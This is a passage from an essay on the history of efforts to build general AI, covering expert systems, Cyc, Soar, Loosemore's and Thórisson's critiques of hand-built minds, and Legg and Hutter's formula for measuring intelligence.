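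Getting the knowledge was the slowest step, and the team called it the critical bottleneck. More complex fields needed more of an expert's time, and those experts seemed to have less time to give. The team built tools to let doctors enter rules themselves, but doctors could use them without an engineer's help only for very simple subjects. The team also considered having a program read journal articles, but simplifying an article enough for the program would take as much effort as writing the rules. When two experts used different concepts, no tool could reconcile them, so the team put one person in charge of keeping the knowledge base consistent.

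Expert systems were also brittle, failing badly just outside the situations their builders had in mind. MYCIN had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, which stopped it from asking silly questions. But when John McCarthy told it that a sample from a male patient was amniotic fluid, the fluid that surrounds a fetus, it accepted this. Evidently nobody had written down where amniotic fluid comes from, which doctors know without ever having needed it as a rule of diagnosis. MYCIN's rules left out most of this background, which also made them poor material for teaching students.

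Large expert systems became hard to maintain. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to check that customers' computer orders included all the necessary parts. In 1987 Elliot Soloway and colleagues reported that XCON had grown to about 6,200 rules and that roughly half of them changed every year as the company's products changed. The work of entering knowledge therefore continued for as long as the system was in use.

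The MYCIN team planned to try the program on hospital wards but never did, and retired its knowledge base in 1978. Few doctors wanted to type answers to 50 questions about one patient, and the computers the program needed were too expensive. These were good reasons not to use MYCIN, but they are weak evidence about whether knowledge engineering could produce general intelligence.

### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

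Douglas Lenat drew a different lesson from brittleness. His early programs had searched for new mathematical ideas and game strategies, but each stopped finding them after a promising start. Yuxi Liu writes in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) that this convinced Lenat that a machine needs a vast foundation of common sense. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter that common sense by hand.

Lenat (1995) gave examples of what his staff entered into Cyc: people eat only when they are awake; their noses are usually visible, but their hearts are not; half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of it, but half a table is not a table. The staff wrote such statements in a logical language, and an inference engine combined them to reach conclusions that nobody had entered. Lenat expected that once Cyc had enough of this knowledge, it would start learning by reading, and people would no longer have to supply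 everything.

This makes Cyc an unusually good test of whether more hand-entered knowledge brings generality. According to the IT History Society, Lenat estimated in 1986 that Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years, although other accounts put his estimate at 1,000 person-years or more. *Douglas B. Lenat*, an obituary circulated by the mailing list PlanetKR, says that he and his collaborators eventually spent more than 2,000 person-years and wrote over 25 million rules. Liu gives about 30 million assertions and a cost of $200 million. These counts may not all measure the same thing, but Cyc clearly grew far beyond the size at which Lenat had expected to finish. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's developers considered it ready for use, 31 years into the project.

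Liu judges Cyc a failure because the breakthrough that Lenat kept predicting never came. A defender could say that Cyc was still too small, and the physical symbol system hypothesis could be defended in the same way whenever a program failed. The excuse is weaker for Cyc because Lenat had said roughly how much knowledge would be enough. But other systems that store knowledge as symbols might still succeed, since Cyc tested only one way of writing knowledge down and one way of reasoning with it.

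In his tribute *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, did not expect anyone to replace those models with Cyc. But he thought Lenat had chosen the right goal, because machines still had to represent common sense and reason about it. Language models have since improved a great deal, and they already capture most of the facts on Lenat's list. Lenat was mostly right that such facts were too obvious for anyone to publish. But novelists who never state that people are awake when they eat still write thousands of scenes in which they are, and a network trained on enough novels can learn the pattern.

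### Newell's twenty questions

While some researchers were collecting knowledge, others worried that their field was not making cumulative progress. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Newell (1973) raised this worry about psychology. Asked to comment on the papers at a symposium, he admired nearly all of them but was distressed that he could not see how they would ever add up to a theory of the mind.

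Newell thought psychologists mostly discovered a phenomenon, such as the time it takes someone to recognise a rotated letter, and then tried to explain it by settling a question with two possible answers. They asked, for example, whether the mind searches its memory one item at a time or all at once, or whether a skill is innate or learned. He listed nearly sixty phenomena and about two dozen such questions. Each answer in a game of twenty questions narrows down the possibilities, but he thought another thirty years of good psychology experiments might only make both lists longer.

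Newell's most ambitious remedy was to build one program that performed many different mental tasks. Researchers who build a separate model for each experiment can give it whatever parts that experiment seems to require. If the same program has to play chess, remember a list and solve a puzzle, a change that improves its chess may worsen its memory, so the results on each task limit how the program can be designed for the others.

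In the 1980s Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom built such a program, called Soar. It treats every task as a search for steps that lead from the current situation to a goal. When its rules do not determine which step to take, Soar treats the choice as a smaller problem to solve first. It then stores the answer as a new rule, so it can act at once next time. Newell argued in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990) that psychology was ready for theories that explain all of thinking with one set of mechanisms, and he offered Soar as a candidate. He worked on it until his death in 1992, as Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015) recounts.

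Soar handled a wide range of tasks with one set of mechanisms, and researchers used it to model both simple reactions and long problem solving. This partly answered Newell's complaint about scattered theories. But people still wrote the starting rules for each task. Storing answers made Soar faster at problems it could already represent and did much less to give it knowledge that nobody had put in, so the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck largely remained.

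### Misleading names and unfinished programs

Drew McDermott wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976) that AI researchers had worse habits than psychologists. He was an AI researcher himself and admitted to the mistakes he ridiculed.

One mistake was to name part of a program after the ability it was supposed to have. A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was meant to demonstrate. McDermott suggested giving it a meaningless name such as G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood anything. He thought the General Problem Solver had caused a lot of needless excitement, and that "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been a better name. A second mistake was to assume that a program's internal notation should look like English, which made the notation seem to mean more than the program could use.

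The third mistake was to write about programs that did not exist. A researcher builds version I, finds out what is wrong with it, and describes an improved version II as if finding the faults had fixed them. The next student reads the paper and assumes that someone has solved the problem. McDermott thought the field badly needed carefully documented failures, because a clear account of why a technique failed would save others from trying it again. The MYCIN book is a good example of what he was asking for. He also thought that people in other fields had faults just as bad, which is probably true.

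### Problems that may have no short theory

Readers may learn very little even from an honest report of a working program. David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, argued in *Artificial Intelligence—A Personal View* (1977) that a proper solution to a problem consists of an account of what to compute and why, and an algorithm that computes it. He called this a Type 1 theory. Fourier analysis, which breaks a signal into simple waves, is an example. Mathematicians can define the right answer exactly, and programmers can choose among several ways of calculating it. Once someone has found a Type 1 theory for a problem, nobody has to do that work again, whereas a program that performs well for unknown reasons may be useless to whoever tries the next problem.

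But Marr thought that some problems might have no such theory. In a Type 2 problem, many processes act at once, and their interaction is "its own simplest description". His candidate was protein folding, in which a long chain folds into a particular shape. At each moment, a few of the many forces on the chain determine what happens next. A theory would be wrong if it left most of these forces out, but hardly simpler than the folding itself if it included them all.

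Marr advised researchers to work on problems that probably had a Type 1 theory. He admitted that they could never be sure, because failing to find a theory does not prove that none exists. His distinction matters for the procedure claim because a builder who wants to construct intelligence to order presumably needs something like a Type 1 theory of it, and careful analysis will not produce one if intelligence is a Type 2 problem.

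That would not make intelligence impossible to build. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold, trained on protein shapes that biologists had already worked out, predicted the shapes of many proteins with an accuracy close to that of laboratory measurements. It did so without producing a short theory of how a protein chain folds.

### Cohen's count of the conference papers

In *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, Paul Cohen (1991) examined 150 of the papers published at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's 1990 conference, which had received 926 submissions. He found two separate ways of working, neither of them enough for both designing AI systems and understanding them. Some researchers defined a formal model and proved theorems about it or derived an algorithm from it, but seldom showed that it mattered to a working system. Others built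 large systems and described them, but seldom explained or predicted their behavior.

Cohen later summarised the results for the 150 papers in a textbook on experimental methods. Only 42% reported running a program on more than one example, 30% demonstrated a program's performance in some way, and 21% stated a hypothesis or made a prediction. These figures slightly overstate the neglect of experiments, because some of the papers were purely mathematical and had no program to run. But the MYCIN team had compared their program with human experts in a blinded evaluation more than ten years earlier, and most of the field had not followed their example.

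In Cohen's proposed mixed method, researchers would model how a system's design and surroundings affect its behaviour. They would use the model to predict what the system will do, test the prediction experimentally, explain any surprises, and then try to extend the explanation to other systems. Correctly predicting how a new design will behave would go beyond showing that one program works on one example, and would be a step towards a procedure for constructing systems.

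### Simon's defence of building first

Simon thought the field was drifting too far towards mathematics. In an abstract for that year's national conference, Simon (1993) complained that the journal *Artificial Intelligence* was publishing fewer papers about programs that showed intelligence and more that proved theorems about it. He wrote that most of what anyone understood about machine intelligence had come from building many programs and examining how they performed. He developed the argument in *Artificial Intelligence: An Empirical Science* (1995), where he again relied on the history of the field.

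People who wanted theory first had a reasonable case. The field had produced thousands of programs but few general laws, and they did not want to go on guessing. Simon answered that theory comes from examining what people have built, so waiting for theory would remove the evidence needed to develop it. The field's history up to then mostly supported him. Nobody could have deduced from logic that 450 rules would be enough to prescribe for meningitis. Theorems about search often concern the worst case, whereas a heuristic only has to do well on the problems that actually come up.

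But building more programs does not automatically lead to a theory, as both Newell and Cohen had seen. The history of the steam engine does support Simon. Engineers had used steam engines to pump water out of mines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot, in 1824, worked out the principle that limits the efficiency of any heat engine. They could then calculate how much room for improvement was left. Carnot succeeded because heat engines have a short theory, and in 1995 nobody knew whether intelligence has one. If intelligence is a Type 2 problem, researchers could follow Simon's advice for another century and build much better programs, yet still have to run each one to find out what it could do.

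## The argument that minds cannot be assembled by hand, 2004–2014

Marr had advised researchers to avoid problems that might have no short theory. Richard Loosemore and Kristinn Thórisson thought that anyone who wanted to build a general intelligence would have to face such a problem. They argued separately that AI had no workable method for building a mind, and that the usual approach, in which people design the parts and then fit them together, would never provide one. Both men wanted to build a general intelligence and did not think it was impossible. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith later argued from the mathematics of complex systems that nobody could ever build one.

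### Loosemore's complex systems problem

Richard Loosemore set out his argument in *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology* (2007), a paper in a volume that Goertzel and Wang edited. He called a system complex if the behaviour of the whole shows clear regularities but nobody can derive that behaviour from the rules its parts follow (the local-global gap).

1. Complex systems have a local-global gap.
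2. Intelligence depends, at least in part, on mechanisms of the kind that produce such a gap.
3. Nobody can therefore start from the intelligent behaviour they want and work out which mechanisms would produce it.
4. Researchers should instead build many candidate mechanisms, test them systematically, and record how each one affects the behaviour of the whole.

A bridge engineer can work backwards from a load to the thickness of a beam because an equation connects them. If no equation connects a mind's mechanisms to its intelligence, a designer can't work backwards in the same way from the intelligence they want to the mechanisms that would produce it.

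### What the Game of Life shows

Conway's Game of Life, which became famous in 1970, is the standard example of a local-global gap. It takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each alive or dead, with eight neighbours. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and any other live cell dies.

In a horizontal row of three live cells, the middle cell has two live neighbours, so it survives. Each end cell has only one, so both die. The dead cells directly above and below the middle one each touch all three live cells, so they come alive. The row is now a column, and at the next step it becomes a row again. The pattern repeats every two steps, so it is an oscillator with a period of two.

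Most of what happens in Conway's Game of Life is hard to foresee from its rules. The rules include nothing about movement, yet a five-cell pattern called a glider reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Players also wondered whether oscillators, patterns that repeat in place, exist for every period. *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic* (Brown, Karpovich and colleagues, 2023) showed that they do, more than fifty years after the game appeared. Twelve periods were still missing in 2000, and the last two, 19 and 41, were found only in 2023. People filled the gaps with ingenuity and a great deal of computer searching. One project alone has run more than 450 trillion random starting patterns to see what they settle into. Under slightly different rules, which also let a live cell survive with one live neighbour or none, mathematicians had answered the same question by 1997.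 Nobody could have told from the two sets of rules that the question would take a quarter of a century longer to answer for one than for the other.

This supports Loosemore, but Brown and colleagues also describe evidence against him. In 1996 David Buckingham showed how to build an oscillator of any period from 61 upwards. He made a closed track from known components and sent signals round it. The pattern repeats when the signals return to their starting arrangement, so the builder can set the period by adjusting the track. Mike Playle later found a better component, which lowered the minimum period to 43. Someone can therefore design an oscillator with a period of 1,000 and know that it will work before running it.

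This is a construction procedure in a world with a local-global gap. People found the components by experiment, but they could then combine them predictably because each component works without disturbing the others. Players have built working computers inside the game this way.

The search also shows that a long failure to build something is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Players already had the parts for oscillators of periods 18, 36 and 40 before anyone announced one. For period 40, they only had to place a period-5 oscillator next to a period-8 one so that the two barely touched, but nobody had thought of doing it.

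### How much of intelligence is complex

Loosemore's conclusion therefore depends on whether a mind can consist of parts that don't interfere with each other, like the components of Buckingham's track. He thought it could not. In complex systems, he said, the parts depend on each other in tangled and nonlinear ways, so a small change in one part may have a large effect elsewhere or none at all. He found mechanisms like this in every proposed design for an intelligent machine, at least once the designer explained how it would learn. Learning creates such dependencies because what a child already knows affects what she notices, which in turn affects what she learns next.

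His argument allowed that much of the mind might be comprehensible. He imagined a mind made of units that stand for concepts such as "chair" or "upside-down". The units compete, sometimes combine into new ones, and mostly behave in ways that make sense. A designer who studied them would naturally build a tidier version, leaving out the 1% of the mechanism that seemed to have no purpose. But that 1% might be keeping the competition in balance, as an obscure species can do for an ecosystem, in which case the tidier version would never become very intelligent. The designer could not work out what was missing, because nothing about the missing mechanism would suggest what it did.

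Searching all possible mechanisms for the missing one might take as much computation as evolution had used. Loosemore therefore wanted researchers to stay as close as they could to the human mind and experiment with variations on it, since evolution had already done the search there. He called this approach "theoretical psychology".

He gave more detail in *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto* (Loosemore, 2013). Psychologists usually look for the best model of each ability, such as recognising words, separately. Loosemore thought that these models would never combine into one theory. Newell had made a similar complaint in 1973. Loosemore proposed writing programs that generate large sets of models by varying their parameters. Researchers could then look for combinations that work together, even if none of the models is the best for its own ability.

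The argument is weakest on how much of intelligence is complex in this sense. Loosemore called human cognition "almost certainly" a partial complex system, but he had no way to measure the complex part. He presented his case as a warning about a risk, and conceded that nobody could find out how large the risk was. He also pointed to the history of AI. If he was right, researchers would make progress on isolated problems, fail to join the results together, and keep starting again, which was roughly what had happened since the 1950s. But slow computers, the combinatorial explosion and a shortage of common-sense knowledge would have produced much the same history. Loosemore added that if he was right, researchers would never find clear evidence of it, because they could always blame their failures on not having worked long enough. That may be true, but it makes his claim very hard to test.

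People who discussed the paper on AGI mailing lists and blogs raised other objections. One was that programmers write useful software even though Alan Turing's work in the 1930s showed that no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do, and that AI should be no different. Loosemore answered that his argument rested on the particular kinds of mechanism that intelligence seems to need, not on theorems about all possible programs. His answer is reasonable but limited. Programmers succeed because they choose parts whose effects they can mostly keep separate, and Loosemore doubted that anyone could do this with a mind.

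Another critic argued that some unpredictability is harmless. A planning program has to search through many possible plans, and if its designer could predict which one it would choose, there would be no need to run it. Deep Blue's programmers could not have predicted its move in a given position, but they understood why it chose strong moves. The critic accepted that very hard problems might require approximations that researchers would have to find by experiment because nobody can derive them from theory. Loosemore replied that his argument did not rely on the difficulty of planning, since a skilled designer might go on improving a planner for decades. He worried that the whole design might be of a type that could never become generally intelligent, however much anyone improved it.

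A further objection comes from physics. An engineer can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for similar shortcuts in one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life. They grouped neighbouring cells into larger "supercells" and checked them only at regular intervals. Described this way, even some automata with very complicated behaviour followed simpler rules, and some became predictable. So a system can be impossible to predict in detail and still have a useful theory at a coarser level. The result doesn't establish that intelligence has such a theory, and nobody in 2007 could point to one.

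### Eighty modules and a decade of practice

In *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I* (2009), Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University, gave the name "constructionist" to AI in which people design the overall structure and write the parts by hand. Researchers divide intelligence into problems small enough for a student or a small team and hope that someone will combine the solutions later. Thórisson had spent nearly two decades building the kind of system he came to criticise, and he was one of the few people who had tried to combine the solutions.

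He described two systems. One gave Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO enough vision, speech and gesture to play board games with children. The other was an artificial radio host that learned, while talking to people, to avoid interrupting them or leaving awkward pauses. Both were made of modules, which were separate programs for jobs such as detecting an object or deciding when to speak. The modules communicated by posting messages on shared boards. His largest systems had over 80 modules. Most modules were a few pages of code, but two or three had thousands of lines.

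Thórisson and his colleagues published the Constructionist Design Methodology in 2004 to make such systems manageable. It let teams add modules without redesigning everything else, and researchers used it in three laboratories. After a decade of experience, Thórisson concluded that it could work for systems with millions of lines of code, but that the improvement over ordinary software methods was "at best linear". Doubling the effort would at most roughly double what a team could build, and he thought general intelligence would need a vastly larger and more complex system.

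Meanwhile the difficulties grew faster, because modules that work well alone can interfere with each other in rare and confusing ways. Thórisson reported that these interaction problems multiply exponentially as a system grows. Doubling a system from 80 modules to 160 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 3,160 to 12,720. Some faults appear only when several modules are in particular states at once, and the number of possible groups grows exponentially, which may explain what Thórisson reported. Ten modules can form about a thousand groups of two or more, and twenty can form over a million.

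But most of those groups never cause trouble, and Thórisson did not publish a count of the problems his teams had met. His evidence was his judgment as an experienced builder, and he acknowledged that readers might think his two examples unrepresentative. Aircraft makers and telephone companies also build systems from many parts, and they control the interactions by strictly limiting how the parts can affect each other. Thórisson knew this but thought it would not work for general intelligence, mainly because some mental abilities involve nearly every part of the mind.

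### Attention and learning across the whole system

The clearest example is attention, by which Thórisson meant the way a system distributes its computing resources over everything it could be thinking about, including its own thoughts. Suppose a robot is playing a board game with a child, and the child starts to cry. A person would stop planning the next move, look at the child's face, and listen to the tone of her voice rather than the words. A coordinating program can switch whole modules on and off, as in Thórisson's systems, but it cannot make a speech recogniser detect distress if programmers built it only to output words. The recogniser in Thórisson's systems came from another company, and nobody on his team could see inside it. A separate attention module can't distribute resources properly unless it has access to the insides of all the other modules.

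Learning raises the same difficulty. The radio host could learn better timing because its programmers had included modules for that purpose. If it had detected something about a guest that could help it choose better questions, it could have used that information only if the programmers had already set up one module to send it to another. Learning across the whole system would sometimes require changing what the modules did and how they were connected, but the programmers had fixed both in advance.

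The argument works against systems made of large, closed modules, but it doesn't rule out every handwritten system. Soar, for example, used one learning mechanism for all its tasks. Thórisson could fairly reply that Soar only added rules to a structure that never changed. Still, the example shows that he combines two objections, one to handwritten code and one to large, closed modules. A designer might be able to avoid such modules while still writing the code by hand.

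Thórisson (2012) wrote in *A New Constructivist AI* that no AI architecture yet combined system-wide attention, system-wide learning and the ability to draw analogies. He told Luke Muehlhauser in *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI* (2014) that he had tried to extend his own design method to cover such abilities but could not find a way. He concluded that every method of that kind was at fault.

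### Growing a system from a seed

Thórisson instead proposed "constructivist" AI, a reference to the psychologist Jean Piaget's idea that children construct their own knowledge. People would write only a small "seed" program, which would build most of the rest of the system as it gained experience. Thórisson listed five things researchers would have to work out.

The system has to understand time, including how long its own thinking takes, or it cannot plan to finish thinking before it needs to act. It needs feedback loops throughout so that it can compare results with its expectations and correct itself. It has to recognise patterns across large parts of its own activity, for instance to notice that an approach it used on one problem would help with another. Its components have to be small and open to inspection, because a program can only rebuild itself from parts it can analyse. People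 would also need new programming languages and tools for designing systems that change their own structure.

Instead of 80 modules, he had in mind hundreds of thousands, each no bigger than a short function. He knew of one such system, a program called Loki, which took part in live theatre performances in Paris in 2005. His colleague Eric Nivel's software had made it possible. Loki showed that ordinary computers could run such a system, and also how little anyone knew about building or debugging one.

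Thórisson admitted that he had no recipe for moving faster towards general intelligence. A commentary on his paper, *self assembly consciousness* (2010), also noted the lack of detailed instructions. Thórisson had described what the finished system should be able to do to itself, but left open how to write a seed that would grow into it.

### What AERA learned

His group's most serious attempt was AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues used Wang's working definition of intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. The three adjectives in AERA's name describe how they hoped to achieve this. "Autocatalytic" means the system uses components it has already made to help make more. "Endogenous" means its behaviour comes from its own operation and goals, so an outsider can instruct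 it but cannot directly reprogram it. "Reflective" means it can examine its own workings.

AERA starts with a seed that contains basic knowledge and the goals its designers have chosen. As it observes events, it forms small models of what leads to what, and uses them to predict what will happen next and to plan how to reach its goals. It relies less on models that predict badly. AERA does all of this at once, because a system acting in the real world must keep observing while it plans. The designers prevented AERA from rewriting the part that manages its goals, so that it could not remove the limits they had set.

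In the main demonstration, AERA watched two people hold a mock television interview and learned to take part in one itself, using speech and gesture. The people discussed recycling cans, bottles and similar objects, with a vocabulary of about 100 words. Nobody gave AERA a grammar, so it had to learn by observation which words went together, what people were pointing at, and when it was its turn to speak.

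This was an impressive result for a small group in 2013, and it showed that a program can extend itself considerably from a handwritten seed. It did not show generality, because Nivel and colleagues were aiming for a machine that learns many unfamiliar tasks in many unfamiliar environments, and the demonstration covered one type of conversation. They also allowed AERA to rely on specialised devices for tasks such as speech recognition, so some of the hardest work could still be done by conventional software. In his conversation with Muehlhauser, Thórisson made fun of people who saw steady progress towards general intelligence in Deep Blue, robot vacuum cleaners and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson. By that standard, one learned interview is little evidence of such progress either. Thórisson acknowledged that it was completely unclear whether AERA could reach human-level intelligence, and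 that it was fair to think its chances were slim.

A seed also needs the right content. Thórisson (2020) later argued in *Seed-Programmed Autonomous General Learning* that it must refer from the start to things the system can observe, and that anything new must share some feature with what the system already knows. These conditions are plausible, but they are far from enough for a builder to know what to write.

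### Neural networks as a test of both arguments

The systems that became broadly capable in the following decade were neural networks, and much about them fits Thórisson's diagnosis. Training produces the internal organisation of a large language model, which nobody writes by hand. In 2013 Nivel and colleagues could fairly say that learning systems typically handled a single predefined task. Language models now translate, write programs and answer medical questions with a single set of weights, and no team had to build and connect a separate module for each task.

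But they did not get there by following Thórisson's prescription. People still choose the architecture, and the network does not redesign it. Its weights are small components, but the network cannot read them or reason about them. Most models also stop changing their weights when training ends, whereas AERA was supposed to keep learning for as long as it ran. The computer scientist Jeff Clune later proposed AI-generating algorithms, in which learning would also produce the architecture and the training tasks. His proposal is closer to what Thórisson wanted.

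The comparison is more damaging to Loosemore's argument about search. He thought that a designer who lacked some essential mechanism would have to search for it almost blindly, because its form would give no clue to its function. In the Game of Life, the search often is nearly blind, because changing a single cell can destroy an oscillator and the result seldom shows which cell to change instead. In a neural network, by contrast, a tiny change to a weight usually changes the error only slightly, so training can improve the network step by step without anyone understanding what each weight contributes. Builders can therefore reach a working system without a theory of how its local parts produce its global behavior.

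Loosemore was right about the gap, which still exists. Nobody derived from the rule for adjusting weights that a network trained to predict text could explain a joke. Developers test many variations and keep what works, as he recommended. He also advised staying close to human psychology, but developers have built systems with a wide range of abilities without doing so. The training text comes from people and carries a good deal of their thinking, as his defenders could point out, but copying what people have written is a very different method from copying the mechanisms of the mind.

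Loosemore had some sympathy with neural networks. His framework in *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto* was a generalised form of connectionism, the branch of psychology that models the mind as a network of simple units. He might reasonably count the success of deep learning as partial support. However, he wanted researchers to map systematically how mechanisms affect behaviour, and a company does not do this by training and releasing one large model.

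Thórisson denies that neural networks are the self-constructing systems he called for. He told Muehlhauser in 2014 that every existing approach, including those based on networks, was constructionist, and he contrasted AERA's explicit logic with networks whose inner workings nobody could see. In *The Future of AI Research*, Thórisson and Minsky (2022) still recommended a constructivist starting point. They argued that general intelligence requires a single system that represents causes, reasons about them, and develops its own knowledge step by step. Computer Weekly reported Thórisson's prediction that a new paradigm would replace artificial neural networks over the next three decades. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022), two of whom also helped design AERA, argued in *The Holon System* that a deployed deep learning model cannot be generally intelligent by their definition, which requires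 a system to do new work on command.

They have a point about networks that cannot retain what they learn from their work once they are in use. But calling networks constructionist uses the word much more broadly than Thórisson did. He introduced it for systems whose parts people write by hand, and he blamed this method for the systems' small size and narrow abilities. Networks confirmed that part of his diagnosis when they became large and broadly capable without being written by hand, whether or not they ever become the kind of system he wanted.

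## Estimating the distance without a measure, 2005–2021

Loosemore and Thórisson thought their field was barely getting closer to general intelligence. Many of their colleagues thought it was making steady progress, and neither side could prove the other wrong. To estimate an arrival time, a driver needs a scale such as kilometres, the car's present position, the position of the destination and a speed. A driver who has covered 120 kilometres of a 400-kilometre trip and is travelling at 80 kilometres an hour has three and a half hours to go.

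Chess programmers could measure how far their programs were from the best human players and how fast they were improving. Programs and people have ratings on the same scale, so anyone could plot the best program's rating year by year and extend the line to the world champion's. In 1990 Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did it in 1997. General intelligence had no agreed scale, so researchers had no agreed way to measure how far away it was or how fast AI was approaching it. Some tried to construct a scale, while others looked for ways to forecast without one.

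### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, worked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter on the most ambitious scale for measuring intelligence. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) condensed definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into one: intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. In one of the paper's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess. Its best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time.

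Their formula adds up an agent's results across all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- **π** is the agent, and **Υ(π)** is its universal intelligence.
- **μ** is an environment. The sum **Σ** runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
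- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A trillion random coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one has a weight of about one in a million.

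Legg and Hutter needed weights because nobody can give infinitely many environments an equal share. They based theirs on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 next. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

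The formula does rank some agents sensibly. Deep Blue gets a high reward at chess but very little anywhere else, and chess has a small weight because it is complex. A crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward will get some reward in almost every environment, including the simplest ones, which have the most weight. It therefore scores higher than Deep Blue, which is the right order for a measure of generality.

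But nobody can calculate the score, because nobody can calculate K. To find the shortest program that produces a given result, someone would have to run all the shorter ones and check what they produce. Some of them never stop, and Turing proved that no general method can identify which. A 500-bit description of an environment shows that its complexity is at most 500 bits, but there may be a shorter description. Legg and Hutter accepted this. They said they were offering a definition, which a practical test could approximate by trying an agent in a large random sample of environments. Legg and Veness worked on such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They believed that without a more precise definition of intelligence, researchers would have no reliable way to measure progress towards general intelligence.

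An agent's intelligence score also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Suppose one agent is good at chess and another at mazes. In a language that describes the maze in 10 bits and chess in 20, the maze has about a thousand times the weight, so the maze agent will probably rank higher. A language with the rules of chess built in could reverse the order. Switching languages changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Ten bits matter little to a complexity of a million bits, but each bit doubles or halves a weight in the intelligence formula, so a 10-bit difference changes the weight by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines, but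 admitted that they had no elegant way to choose the machine.

They also did not know where people would fall on this scale. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they wondered whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms. They knew the position of only one agent, AIXI, Hutter's theoretical perfect agent, which has the highest possible score but which no computer can run. So even someone who accepts the formula as a scale does not know where present machines or people fall on it.

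### Milestones without an order

In October 2009, twelve researchers, including Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, met at the University of Tennessee to draw up a roadmap for AGI. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) reported that they began with "neither a well-defined starting point nor a commonly agreed upon target result".

They borrowed both from child development. The map runs from birth to adulthood, with Piaget's stages of individual thinking along one side and the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's stages of social learning along the other. The goal at the far end, proposed by Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, is a system that can learn to do most paid jobs. The scenarios in between include learning unfamiliar video games, attending a preschool, and working through a school reading curriculum. Another comes from Apple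 co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that any robot would ever walk into a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee. The robot has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and work out how to use whatever equipment is there, which most ten-year-olds could do after a little practice.

The group did not choose one of these as the test because its members had no agreed definition of general intelligence and thought human abilities too varied for a single fine-grained measure. A competition would also have to rank the tasks by priority, and the research schools disagreed on the ranking. People working on robots that develop like infants wanted to start with perception and movement, while those working on logic wanted to start with language and reasoning. A competition with any fixed order would have measured how closely a project followed one school's plan.

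This decision was sensible, because in 2023 language models were passing professional exams while robots still struggled in unfamiliar kitchens, so a system could be near the end of one route and near the start of another. But it also means that the map cannot be used to calculate a distance. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, lists the coffee test, a robot that earns a degree by attending a university, and Nilsson's employment test, and describes them as probably in ascending order of difficulty. The success of language models on exams suggests that the degree may be easier for a machine than the coffee test, at least if it can take the degree without a body.

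Adams and colleagues suggested a rough way to report progress. They listed 14 areas of competence, including memory, planning and social interaction. A system that did well on tasks covering half of them, in several scenarios, would have made very substantial progress, and one that covered 90% would be almost there. But this treats the areas as equally hard, and the last 10% could take longer than everything before it. They also cited a warning from John Laird and Robert Wray that an architecture that meets some of the requirements may be impossible to extend to the rest, so a project at 50% could be at a dead end. Adams and colleagues conceded that they saw no obvious way to turn the map into a precise measure of progress.

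### A collection of old forecasts

Without a measure of how far off general intelligence was, people asked experts when it would arrive. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of MIRI examined how good those predictions had been. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

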